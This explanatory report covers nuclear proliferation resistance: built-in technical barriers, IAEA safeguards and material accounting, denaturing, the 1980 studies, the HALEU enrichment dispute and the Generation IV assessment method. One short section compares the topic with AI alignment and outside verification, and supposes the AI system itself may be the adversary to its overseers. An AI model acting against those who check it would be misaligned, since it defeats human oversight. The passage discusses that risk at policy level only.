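# Proliferation Resistance and Safeguards by Design: Built-in Barriers, Outside Inspection and the Comparison with AI Alignment

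## Built-in barriers, outside inspection and the state as adversary

Proliferation resistance is the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that makes it harder for the state that controls it to use it for weapons. The system consists of the reactors and the plants that make, store and reprocess their fuel. Engineers can build in barriers, such as a fuel that is of little use in a bomb. Governments can also let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check civil nuclear plants around the world. Much of the debate in the field is about how well either approach works without the other.

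### From power generation to weapons material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. Enrichment plants, which today usually consist of thousands of gas centrifuges, raise the proportion. The same centrifuges can produce the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Most of the separation work goes into the early stages, so a state with a stock of reactor fuel has already done well over half the work needed to reach that level.

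While a reactor runs, uranium-238, which makes up most of its fuel, captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. A large power reactor produces about 200 kg of plutonium a year, contained in intensely radioactive spent fuel. Reprocessing plants dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium, which the state can then put into fresh fuel or into a weapon. The IAEA sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg, roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

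Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the steps that cause the most concern. *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles* (Scherer, Bojja and colleagues) classes both, along with the fabrication of metal fuel, as highly attractive to a state seeking weapons. An ordinary reactor that burns low-enriched uranium, in a country with neither kind of plant, is a lesser concern. *Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments* (Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues, 2023) lists four things a state seeking weapons needs: enough nuclear material, access to technology, specialised knowledge and skills, and time. A barrier can work on any of them, but many of the barriers that engineers propose do little more than delay the state.

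Early nuclear systems grew out of weapons programmes, and their designers optimised them to make weapons material, as Zentner recounts in *Nuclear Proliferation*. Later designers cared about safety, cost and waste. The UK's National Nuclear Laboratory acknowledges in a 2019 position paper that current reactors and fuel cycles were not designed to be inherently proliferation resistant, and that some of them rely on institutional measures to control access to nuclear material.

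### What inspectors do

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material and plants stay in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. All of them except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) undertake to accept safeguards. The usual safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.

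The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists three things inspectors look for in such a state. The first is diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use, whether for a weapon or for unknown purposes. The second is misuse, using a declared plant to make or process undeclared material. In the glossary's example, a reactor operator inserts undeclared uranium targets into the core, lets the neutrons turn part of them into plutonium, and removes them, leaving all the declared fuel in place. The third is undeclared material and activities anywhere else in the country. This last task grew in the 1990s, after the discovery of secret nuclear work in some states whose declared plants were already under inspection. It led in 1997 to a model for additional agreements that give the IAEA more information and wider access.

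At a declared plant, the basic method is material accounting, which resembles a stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator takes the opening stock, adds receipts and subtracts shipments, and the result is what the books say should be there. The operator then measures what is there, and inspectors check both the records and a sample of the measurements:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

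Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, so the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. Powders and liquids have to be measured, and because every measurement has an error, the amount unaccounted for is almost never zero. A plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 10 kg in its accounts, which is more than a significant quantity.

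Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, and a camera over a storage pool records any movement of fuel. A 2012 IAEA study of diversion routes also lists neutron and gamma detectors, along with fixed points where inspectors can measure stocks and flows. Inspectors also check the plant against design information supplied by the state, both during construction and afterwards, because an extra pipe or an unexplained hatch could open a diversion route that would never appear in the accounts.

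None of this physically stops anyone. The glossary refers to "credible assurances" rather than absolute ones, and describes the deterrent as the risk of early detection. An inspector who finds material missing can report it, but governments decide how to respond.

### The state as adversary

In the study of proliferation resistance, the adversary is the host state, meaning the state that owns or controls the plant. It employs or licenses the operators, commands the guards and can order a shipment out through the front gate. Most security engineering instead assumes an intruder. The owner of a bank or refinery, for example, wants it protected, and the guards work for the owner.

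The Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that cooperate on future reactor designs, treats proliferation resistance and physical protection as separate problems. Its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) uses "physical protection" only for defence against theft and sabotage by outsiders, insiders, or both together, whose relevant strengths are knowledge, weapons, numbers and dedication. For proliferation resistance, the Forum's working group assumes that the adversary is a state without nuclear weapons that is under safeguards and physically controls the plant. The relevant strengths are then industrial capacity, money, trained staff and uranium deposits. A state's raid on a neighbour's plant would fall under physical protection, because the neighbour's guards would try to stop it.

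A host state also has options that a thief does not. It can secretly divert material or misuse a plant, or it can do either openly, which specialists call breakout. It can also copy the equipment from its declared plants in a hidden one. Accounting and cameras directly address secret diversion and misuse at declared plants. They can only confirm a breakout, so the useful barriers against it are those that lengthen the time between the decision to break out and the bomb. Bragin, Carlson and Leslie of Australia's safeguards office argue in *Building Proliferation-Resistance into the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that technical barriers should at least make breakout harder and slower. They treat these barriers as reinforcement for institutional ones, chiefly IAEA safeguards.

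The same barrier can be highly effective against a thief but much less so against a state. Spent fuel is to some degree "self-protecting" because its radiation endangers anyone who handles it without heavy shielding. This may well deter a gang of thieves, but a government can build a shielded cell and handle the fuel by remote control. *Proliferation Resistance* (Pilat, 2009), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, concludes that states will in most cases be able to process the material and remove such barriers. It also grants that barriers matter more against a state with little technology of its own, and the IAEA's 2012 study likewise found that their strength depends on what the state can do.

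Buying a reprocessing plant increases that capability, because the country acquires people who know how to reprocess. Zentner warns that this know-how can serve a weapons programme even where the technology on sale is itself hard to misuse. An assessor has to decide whether to judge the state as it is before or after it gets the plant, and the Generation IV working group asks assessors to make that assumption explicit.

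Pilat also raises a political difficulty. If built-in barriers do little against advanced industrial states, those states may argue that only less advanced states should bear the cost, and the less advanced states can fairly call that discrimination. On this view, cheap measures that barely disturb a plant's operation are the most likely to be widely accepted.

The hope for a purely technical answer nonetheless goes back at least to 1946, when an American proposal suggested "denaturing" uranium and plutonium for civil use. Two large studies around 1980, one international and one American, concluded that no technological arrangement would be immune to a state determined to have a weapon. Hardly anyone in the field now disputes this, but the value of a barrier that falls short of immunity is still an open question.

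### The Como definition

The generally used definition of proliferation resistance comes from a workshop that the IAEA sponsored in Como, Italy, in October 2002 and published as its technical report STR-332. Under this definition, a nuclear energy system is resistant to the extent that it hinders a state that wants nuclear explosives from diverting nuclear material, producing more without declaring it, or misusing technology. The degree of resistance results from a combination of technical design, plant operation, institutional arrangements and safeguards.

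The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project*, a 2021 report on assessment tools, treats resistance as a measure of how difficult a path to weapons would be, whatever the state's intentions. Risk also depends on how likely the state is to try. A country with no interest in weapons may run a plant with poor resistance at very low risk, and an election can change that risk without any change to the plant.

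The workshop divided the sources of resistance into intrinsic features and extrinsic measures. Intrinsic features result from the technical design of the system. Innovation News Network's *Designing nuclear energy systems with non-proliferation in mind* gives the examples of a reactor whose fuel nobody can reach while it is running and a plant with few points of access. Extrinsic measures result from the decisions and undertakings of states, such as IAEA inspection or a bilateral agreement that attaches conditions to the sale of a reactor.

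Engineering and inspection overlap in the text's definition of intrinsic features, which includes "those that facilitate the implementation of extrinsic measures". A fixed mounting for a camera is therefore an intrinsic feature, and so is a storage pool in which an inspector can see and count every assembly, although neither would delay a state if no inspector ever came. A plant with few access points both obstructs diversion and helps inspectors, because it has fewer ways to take material out and needs fewer cameras. Since a host state controls the doors, the cameras are probably the larger part of the obstacle it faces.

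Specialists use "safeguardability" to mean how easily a plant can be put under effective and efficient safeguards. Pilat describes designing for safeguardability as spanning the divide between intrinsic and extrinsic measures, and Zentner thinks it is a more productive aim than searching for technologies that nobody could misuse. This approach is now called safeguards by design and has official guidance. Whitlock (2025) discusses it in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*.

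### A dispute over scope

The IAEA and the Generation IV forum both accept the Como definition and count both kinds of barrier. The basic principle of the IAEA's assessment method is that both are essential and neither is sufficient by itself.

PRO-AR&FC, an American project that began in 2024, instead looks for changes to advanced reactors and their fuel cycles that would make weapons material harder to produce, extract or use. The US National Nuclear Security Administration sponsors the project, and several national laboratories carry it out. In *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology*, Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues state that their definition differs from the IAEA's and that they consider only intrinsic features. Their draft list of twelve attributes includes the fissile material a reactor can produce each year per unit of thermal power, the number of items a state would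 have to remove to obtain one significant quantity, the days needed to convert the removed material into metal, and whether the reactor has operating modes such as refuelling while it runs. None of the twelve concerns how easily an inspector could count or measure the material.

The narrower scope is reasonable, partly because a reactor company controls its fuel and floor plan but has no say over which treaties its customers sign. It also suits the project's emphasis on reproducible results, since two teams with the same drawings should get the same values for most of the attributes. The drawback is that a design can improve on every attribute while becoming harder to inspect.

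A reprocessing plant that leaves plutonium mixed with some of the radioactive fission products, and never separates it in pure form, does well on the American list. A state would have to remove more material to obtain 8 kg of plutonium, and would need additional steps and more days to turn it into pure metal. Under the Como definition the assessor must also consider how the mixture affects inspection, and Pilat points out that high radiation levels interfere with material accounting and make safeguards measurements far more difficult. Whether the plant is more or less resistant than a conventional one then depends on how the assessor weighs weeks of extra chemistry against a lower chance of detection. The intrinsic-only definition does not require that comparison.

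### Artificial intelligence, and the evidence available

Artificial intelligence presents a similar choice. Developers can try to align a system, which in the basic sense means training it to have the aims and dispositions that they and its users intend. Outside verification allows other people to check the system, or the company that builds it, through tests, monitoring, audits or controls on hardware, without relying on the system to behave well. These approaches resemble built-in barriers and inspectors, but the adversary is harder to identify. A reactor has no aims, so the adversary is its owner. With an AI system, it may be the developer, a user who retrains a published model, or the system itself.

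The nuclear evidence comes in several kinds that differ a good deal in strength. Physicists can calculate how much heat and radiation a given mixture of plutonium emits, and how that affects a weapon. Panels of experts can rate the difficulty of a route to a weapon that nobody has taken. Designers and inspectors have experience of real plants, and historians have the record of which states sought weapons and where they found their material. AI researchers can also run experiments in which they train copies of one model with and without a restriction, then attack each copy as often as they like.

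No one can test what prevents proliferation by assigning reactor designs to governments at random, withholding inspectors from half of them and waiting thirty years. States choose their own plants, some of them with a weapon already in mind, so a link between a type of plant and a weapons programme does not show which led to the other. There have been few programmes, and their records are often secret. Success is even harder to observe, since a government that gave up because it feared detection may leave the same record as one that never wanted a bomb. The IAEA's glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", although it is an aim of the whole safeguards system. The Generation IV working group's method does not estimate the likelihood of an attempt. Its analysts assume that the state has decided to try, and assess the obstacles that the plant and the inspectors would present.

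## Calculations of whether nuclear material can be made unusable in weapons

The most ambitious built-in barrier would be a material that runs a reactor but will not work in a bomb. Inspectors would have little to worry about, however much of it a state owned. Physicists have been calculating since 1946 whether such a material is possible. Their results are the firmest evidence in the study of proliferation resistance, because an isotope's properties are the same whoever owns it. The answer is a qualified yes for uranium and close to no for plutonium.

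### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority chaired the group. Its one physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the idea, popular at the time, that nations would promise not to build atomic weapons and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

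The consultants unanimously rejected any system that relied on inspection alone. Nuclear power and bombs require much of the same work, so inspectors would often have to guess what the operator of an innocent-looking plant intended. One estimate was that a single enrichment plant of the time would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as accounts. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want the job, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise a new kind of factory. Their main objection was that rival nations with plants that could be turned to weapons work would suspect one another, and that this suspicion would give them a motive for secret programmes.

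The group still wanted inspectors, but with much less to inspect. It proposed that an international authority should own and run every "dangerous" activity, including uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. Nations could carry on the "safe" activities under licence. Denaturing was a way to make more activities count as safe.

The term "denaturing" comes from the alcohol trade, in which distillers add a poison to industrial spirit so that nobody drinks it. A nuclear producer mixes uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element to spoil it as an explosive. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The consultants claimed that denatured material would still work in reactors with no essential loss of effectiveness.

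The consultants also admitted that a nation could reverse the denaturing. It would need an isotope separation plant, smaller than the wartime works at Oak Ridge but still a large undertaking. New methods of making weapons might one day remove that need. If a nation seized the fuel of a power reactor that ran on denatured material, the consultants thought two or three years might pass before it had a small number of weapons, so they called such reactors safe, provided somebody supervised their design, construction and operation. But the reactors would depend on fuel from dangerous ones. For every kilowatt that nations generated safely, the international authority would have to generate about one more in the plants that made the fuel. The group concluded that nobody could design a whole atomic energy programme that was safe regardless of its operators' intentions.

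Public discussion soon made denaturing sound more effective than the consultants had meant. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called a meeting of its leading scientists. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, contains a statement by twelve of them, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg. They wrote that a system of control based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. A nation would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, the scientists thought it unwise to count on even one year.

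The delay therefore depended less on the material than on what else the country had built, and finding that out would require inspection. The world might have years of warning if a country with a denatured stockpile had no hidden separation plant, but very little if it had one.

The United States presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union declined to endorse it that December. Nations kept their own plants, and inspection became the main safeguard, although the consultants had refused to rely on it alone. Pilat notes how far current practice has moved from the consultants' view of inspection.

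### Mixing isotopes

Denaturing does work for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is in effect denatured because it is mostly uranium-238, and anyone who wants weapons material from it has to enrich it further. This greatly hinders thieves, who are unlikely to run a centrifuge plant, but it hinders a state only if the state has no enrichment plant, declared or secret.

The US National Academies judged isotopic dilution effective for uranium but ineffective for plutonium. Plutonium-239 is the best isotope for a weapon, but all the other plutonium isotopes can also undergo fission in one, so diluting it with them adds more weapons-usable material. A state can obtain plutonium by chemically reprocessing spent fuel, without separating isotopes.

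Later proposals relied instead on isotopes whose heat or radiation would make the material harder to use in weapons. One was to add plutonium-238, which gives off so much heat that spacecraft use it as a power source. Another relied on uranium-232, whose decay products emit penetrating gamma rays. It is a contaminant of uranium-233, the fissile material that reactors make from thorium. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980) concluded that plutonium-238 would not prevent the use of plutonium in weapons and that uranium-232 would not effectively protect uranium-233 from misuse. The department withheld its detailed reasoning because such judgements depend on knowledge of how weapons work. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check these conclusions, although weapons laboratories have since published results consistent with them.

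### Barriers that chemistry can remove

A reprocessing plant can also be designed never to produce pure plutonium. In co-processing, the plutonium leaves the plant mixed with uranium, and the mixture goes into new fuel. A thief would have to carry off more material and then separate it. The host state could instead have the operator modify the plant to produce a pure stream, which the Department of Energy acknowledged would be easy. The department thought the steps needed to separate plutonium even from finished mixed fuel were "not formidable".

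The department did see one use for co-processing against a state. If a country had agreed never to separate plutonium, an inspector who found the pure material anywhere in its fuel cycle would have evidence of a violation. In a conventional plant the same discovery would not be evidence of a violation, because pure plutonium is the normal product. Co-processing can therefore make cheating easier to recognise, but only if there is both an agreement and an inspector.

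Some designers would leave the plutonium mixed with other transuranics, the heavy elements neptunium, americium and curium that form alongside it in the reactor. These elements, particularly curium, add heat and radiation, which would make the mixture harder for a thief to handle than plutonium alone. But a state with a reprocessing plant already employs people who separate such elements.

Radiation barriers try to give fresh plutonium fuel some of the protection that spent fuel has. The Department of Energy considered three ways of doing so:

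- Spiking adds a strongly radioactive substance, such as cobalt-60, during processing.
- Partial decontamination leaves some of the original fission products with the plutonium.
- Pre-irradiation exposes the finished fuel to neutrons before it leaves for the power station.

The department expected each measure to add protection against less sophisticated thieves, but it did not expect any of them to have much effect on a sudden diversion by a state that already had a reprocessing plant. Spiking is the easiest to reverse, because the operator can stop adding the cobalt. Partial decontamination may be somewhat harder to reverse, because the plant itself has to change. If a state first had to build a shielded plant, a radiation barrier could delay its weapons by many months.

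Partial decontamination relies on radiation from fairly short-lived fission products, so it works only with fuel that has recently left the reactor. That radiation also fades in storage, making the protected material easier to handle every year.

### The international and American studies of 1980

The United States proposed an international study of these questions in 1977, amid disagreement over how to limit the risks of civil nuclear power. Sixty-six countries eventually took part in the study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE). Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions, counts 134 working-group meetings in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* and describes INFCE as a technical exercise that made no policy recommendations and committed nobody to its results. The US government ran its own study over the same period, the Nonproliferation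 Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP). The Department of Energy published the program's final report in 1980, drawing on more than 50 studies by laboratories, companies, universities and other research groups.

INFCE examined ten technical measures, including denaturing, spiking and co-processing. According to *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memorandum for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the participants concluded that such measures had a powerful influence on the risk of theft but "only a limited influence on reducing the risk of proliferation". They judged safeguards more important than technical measures, and thought institutional arrangements, such as multinational ownership of plants, might also be more important.

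This conclusion was a consensus, which can hide disagreements. Hanrahan wrote the memorandum partly because people were citing INFCE as proof that the United States now favoured reprocessing, which it did not. The participants had also called commercial plutonium a less attractive route to weapons than plutonium made for the purpose. Hanrahan added in the summary that the United States had declared commercial plutonium usable in weapons and that no other nuclear-weapon state had challenged this. Still, governments that disagreed sharply about reprocessing accepted the same conclusion about technical barriers, even though those in favour of reprocessing had good reason to claim that those barriers were more effective.

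NASAP reached a similar conclusion after rating nine measures for plants that recycle plutonium. It found that all nine improved resistance to theft but rated them less effective against states. It cautioned that the benefit against states depended on how easily the operator could modify the plant, or might be small once a country had any reprocessing plant. The Department of Energy preferred to leave the plutonium in spent fuel, and considered this once-through cycle vulnerable only to the most sophisticated threats. If countries did reprocess, it saw more promise in a few large plants serving many customers, and in international control of surplus plutonium, than in making the plutonium harder to handle.

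### Radiation and the accounts

The Department of Energy's ratings also covered the effect of each measure on IAEA inspection. Spiking and partial decontamination both made inspection worse.

Inspectors often measure plutonium by the neutrons and gamma rays it gives off. Cobalt or fission products in the same container give off far more radiation, which can mask the plutonium's signal. Samples for chemical analysis have to pass through shielded cells, and nobody can walk up to a vessel to check a gauge or trace a pipe. In a conventional reprocessing plant, these conditions apply mainly at the front end, where the spent fuel arrives. A radiation barrier extends them through the rest of the building, including the areas that hold the plutonium. The department predicted serious difficulties for material accounting and expected many of the safeguards techniques then under development in the United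 States to stop working altogether.

The IAEA had already concluded that existing accounting methods were inadequate for the large reprocessing plants that countries were planning. If a radiation barrier raised the measurement error from 1 to 2 per cent at a plant handling 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, the uncertainty would double to 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

This may favor a host state, because its operators can remove the barrier when the government decides to break out, while inspectors have to work with poor measurements in all the years before. The case for radiation is much stronger against thieves, who cannot order the plant to stop adding cobalt. The department did acknowledge that spiking and partial decontamination might also hinder secret diversion by a state, presumably because highly radioactive material is hard to move without special equipment. Whether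 that would make up for the weaker accounts depends on the particular plant and its instruments, and cannot be determined from the 1980 ratings. Pilat adds that high radiation would probably raise operating costs.

Some barriers do not have this drawback. The department expected pre-irradiation to have little or no effect on inspection, probably because by then the plutonium is inside finished assemblies that inspectors can count. It judged that passive measures and physical barriers, such as designs that restrict access to the plutonium, would improve inspection.

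### A figure of merit for weapons material

Interest in reprocessing revived in the United States in the 2000s, along with the claim that new chemistry would make the product unattractive to weapon makers. At the Department of Energy's request, scientists from three national laboratories tested the claim by calculation. *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues, 2009) describes a "figure of merit" that measures what assessors call material attractiveness and puts very different materials on one scale.

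The figure combines three properties of the material: its bare critical mass (the smallest amount of the metal that can sustain a chain reaction with nothing around it), the heat it gives off, and the radiation dose near it. A high value for any of them lowers the score. The team tied the scale to existing standards, such as the 20 per cent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and the dose rate at which specialists regard material as self-protecting. Scores fall into four bands, from high attractiveness to very low. The important boundary is between medium and low, because all materials above it are usable, though some may be more convenient than others.

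A second version of the formula adds a penalty for materials that spontaneously emit many neutrons. The team applies it only to relatively unadvanced states that insist on a reliably high yield, which it says are very few. The penalty does not apply to terrorists or other sub-national groups, because any nuclear yield would be enough for them.

Bathke and colleagues used standard reactor codes to calculate what spent fuel contains after different periods in the reactor and in storage, then scored the products of several reprocessing schemes. UREX is a family of processes that separate the heavy elements in various groupings. COEX keeps plutonium together with uranium, PYROX is an electrochemical method that leaves plutonium with the other transuranics, and THOREX treats thorium-based fuel. The later version by Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2012), published under the same title in *Nuclear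 Technology*, also lists PUREX, the established process that yields separated plutonium.

Plutonium from ordinary power reactors came out as attractive to nearly every adversary. It scored lower than plutonium made for weapons, and lower still after a long time in the reactor, but only the second version of the formula put it below the boundary for attractive material. Many people wrongly believe that reactor plutonium is of no interest to a weapon maker, and the team suspects this belief came from applying the neutron penalty to every adversary.

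The isotopes in reactor plutonium therefore mainly hinder a narrow class of state, whereas radiation mainly hinders thieves. By this calculation, the isotopes would not protect the material from a terrorist group that managed to steal it.

Leaving plutonium mixed with neptunium, americium and curium did little to make it less attractive for weapons. Plutonium with neptunium scored the same as plutonium alone. Adding americium and curium lowered the score, but the product was still attractive, and its score rose during storage as the hottest curium isotopes decayed. The team therefore advised operators who intended to reprocess to do so soon and to use the product promptly. Adding plutonium-238 would make the material unattractive to most adversaries only if it made up most of the plutonium, and the team knew of no sustainable source of that much.

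Two treatments did push the score below the boundary. The first was to leave in some of the lanthanides, a group of fission products that give off heat and radiation. But a fuel factory has to remove them before making new fuel, so the protection is lost at the stage where the plutonium is most concentrated. The second was heavy dilution with uranium or thorium. However, the uranium calculations assume that nobody purifies the mixture. According to the paper, purification would take time and some technical ability, but a state with a reprocessing plant already has that ability.

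The team thought none of the schemes justified relaxing inspection or physical security, and the 2012 version repeats that no "silver bullet" fuel cycle had been found. This is strong evidence, partly because the sponsor was the department that hoped to build such plants. The method still involves judgement. Weapons specialists reviewed the formulas and agreed that they captured the main factors as well as an unclassified paper could, so the public can't check what was left out. The standards behind the scale also change. The dose rate that counts as self-protecting had recently risen about fivefold after a technical review, and a mixture that met the old standard might well fail the new one.

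The figure of merit describes only the material. A kilogram of plutonium in a sealed vault under an IAEA camera has the same figure as a kilogram in a military store that no inspector has ever entered. The figure is also the same whether the owner is Switzerland or a government that already has a bomb design. If an operator spikes the plutonium with cobalt, the figure improves, even though inspectors can no longer measure the plutonium properly. Assessors who use the Generation IV method therefore treat the type of material as one measure among several.

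Bathke and colleagues also complain that people often advertise a gain in protection against theft as a gain in proliferation resistance. A company could truthfully report that its fuel is much harder to steal and leave a buyer believing that it is much harder for a government to misuse.

### The dispute over high-assay fuel

The 20 per cent threshold in uranium enrichment is the closest thing to a working form of denaturing, but it is now disputed. Many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10 and 20 per cent uranium-235, while present light-water reactors use uranium with less than 5 per cent. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, reports that some projects need hundreds of kilograms of HALEU and others need tens of tonnes.

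Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts internationally as directly usable in weapons, and anything below that has usually been assumed not to be. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons use is lower, and that the rush towards high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), backed by billions of dollars from the US government, threatens the system of control. They want civil enrichment limited to 10 or 12 per cent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), a press release from the group where Lyman works, called for restrictions based on a security review by several government agencies.

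If the claim is right, a state with a stock of this fuel could skip further enrichment, which is the slowest step and one of those that inspectors or intelligence services might detect. Even if it is wrong, HALEU is a better starting point for enrichment than ordinary fuel, because more of the work is already done. The claim also affects the figure of merit, whose scale uses the 20 per cent line as one of its fixed points. If that line is too high, some mixtures that scored just below the boundary are misclassified.

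Critics soon replied to Kemp and colleagues. In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) found the argument unconvincing in several respects. They held that an enrichment limit should be set by weighing risks against benefits, and that Kemp and colleagues had largely ignored the harm a lower limit would do to nuclear technology. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, raised its own concerns in an open letter to the editor of *Science*.

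Part of this dispute is about physics, and the public cannot settle that part because a full answer would require weapon-design information that nobody should publish. The rest is about how much risk is acceptable, and there Cosgrove and Read have a point. A calculation that a weapon is possible at some enrichment does not show that a state would choose that route when it might build a centrifuge plant and make better material, or how soon inspectors would notice missing fuel. But the same reasoning is also an argument against complacency about the 20 per cent line, which is a convention too.

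Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, gave the US government's first substantial response to the article on 2 January 2025, in a letter to *Science* that NNSA (2025) also issued as a statement. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report on the proliferation risks of HALEU. Hruby listed the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel as important factors alongside enrichment, which suggests that a rule based on a single enrichment percentage would be too crude. Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that the US nuclear industry objected to the idea of an independent study.

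Lyman has proposed setting a quantity of HALEU above which the strictest category of physical security would apply. This would protect against theft but would do little to stop a host state from diverting fuel it owned.

American policy has continued to favour supplying HALEU. *DNN Sentinel* (July 2026), the newsletter of NNSA's non-proliferation office, describes how the office blends surplus highly enriched uranium down to HALEU for industry. The office also helps American companies design safeguards and proliferation resistance into their plants. In August 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that estimates of HALEU demand varied and that supply might fall short in the near term. A shortage would give governments some time to settle the enrichment limit before many countries own reactors that need the fuel.

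## The Generation IV method of expert assessment

A calculation of heat, radiation and critical mass does not depend on who owns the material, but an assessment of a whole plant also has to consider what its owner can do and what inspectors would notice. The best-known method for this kind of assessment comes from the Generation IV International Forum, which in 2002 set the goal that its future reactors should be "the least desirable route" to weapons material. The Forum had no accepted way to measure whether a design met that goal, so in December 2002 it set up a working group to develop one. The group released its method publicly in 2006 and updated it in September 2011 as Revision 6, which analysts still use.

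The method closely resembles reactor safety analysis. A safety engineer picks an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, works out how the plant responds and estimates the consequences. An analyst of proliferation resistance picks a threat, works out how the plant and the inspectors respond, and estimates how hard it would be for the state to succeed. The Generation IV International Forum calls these stages challenges, system response and outcomes. It recommends starting the assessment when designers draw their first flow diagrams, and doing the safety analysis in parallel because both need much of the same information.

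### Choosing the threat

Before looking at the plant, the analysts and the sponsor of the study agree on an adversary. They specify the host state's capabilities, what sort of arsenal it wants, and how it intends to get it. A state that wants one crude device in a hurry may accept material that a state planning a reliable stockpile would refuse. Revision 6 groups the state's options into four threats:

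- Concealed diversion: the state secretly removes declared material.
- Concealed misuse: the state secretly uses a declared plant to make or process undeclared material.
- Breakout: the state openly takes declared material or turns declared plants to weapons work.
- Clandestine facilities: the state makes its material in hidden plants, which may be copies of declared ones.

The method does not estimate the likelihood of an attempt, so every result assumes that the state makes one. A 60 per cent chance of detection means that inspectors would catch this state in six out of ten attempts of this kind. That figure would be the same whether the state had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying or was almost certain to try. The working group leaves the likelihood of an attempt to national threat assessment bodies, which can revise their views from day to day. A reactor may outlast a dozen governments,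 so a forecast of one government's intentions would be of little use to its designer.

For the same reason, analysts may not combine results for different threats. Averaging the results for diversion and breakout would require a weight for each threat, and the obvious weight is its probability, which nobody has estimated. A plant full of cameras might do very well against concealed diversion and badly against breakout, and analysts have to report both results. A study that leaves out breakout will not reveal a weakness to it, so under Revision 6, analysts should consider the full set of threats or state which ones they covered.

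### From plant to pathway

The analysts then divide the nuclear system into elements, such as a reactor, a storage pool or the transport link between two plants. In each element they look for targets, meaning material the state could divert, equipment it could misuse, or technology it could copy. They include even dilute waste, because the state could divert material by sending more of it into the waste than the records show. A large site has many similar targets, so the analysts group them and study a typical or worst case from each group.

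A pathway is the sequence of actions that leads from a target to a weapon. It has three stages: acquiring the material, processing it into a usable form (normally metal) and making the weapon. Each stage has one or more segments. Some take place inside declared plants, where inspectors work, and others in places inspectors may not know about. Most assessments do not examine weapon-making in detail, but allow for its difficulty when they rate the type of material.

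An early study may use only a few coarse segments. As the design becomes more detailed, the analysts can divide the removal of fuel from a building into segments for each exit, kind of container and method of concealment. The number of pathways grows quickly, so the analysts again have to choose representative ones. They are supposed to record why they dropped the others.

### Six measures and their scales

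The analysts estimate six measures for each pathway. Revision 6 suggests a metric for each measure and divides it into five steps, from very low to very high resistance. The analysts may choose other metrics if those suit the threat better.

| Measure | Example metric | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance that the state fails for technical reasons | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
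| Cost | Yearly cost as a share of the military budget | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–100% | over 100% |
| Time | Time from the first action to usable material | under 3 months | 3 months–1 year | 1–10 years | 10–30 years | over 30 years |
| Material type | Ranked categories of material | highly enriched uranium | weapons-grade plutonium | reactor-grade plutonium | "deep-burn" plutonium | low-enriched uranium |
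| Detection probability | Chance that safeguards detect the attempt | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Inspection efficiency | Gigawatt-years of electricity per inspector-day | under 0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 | over 0.3 |

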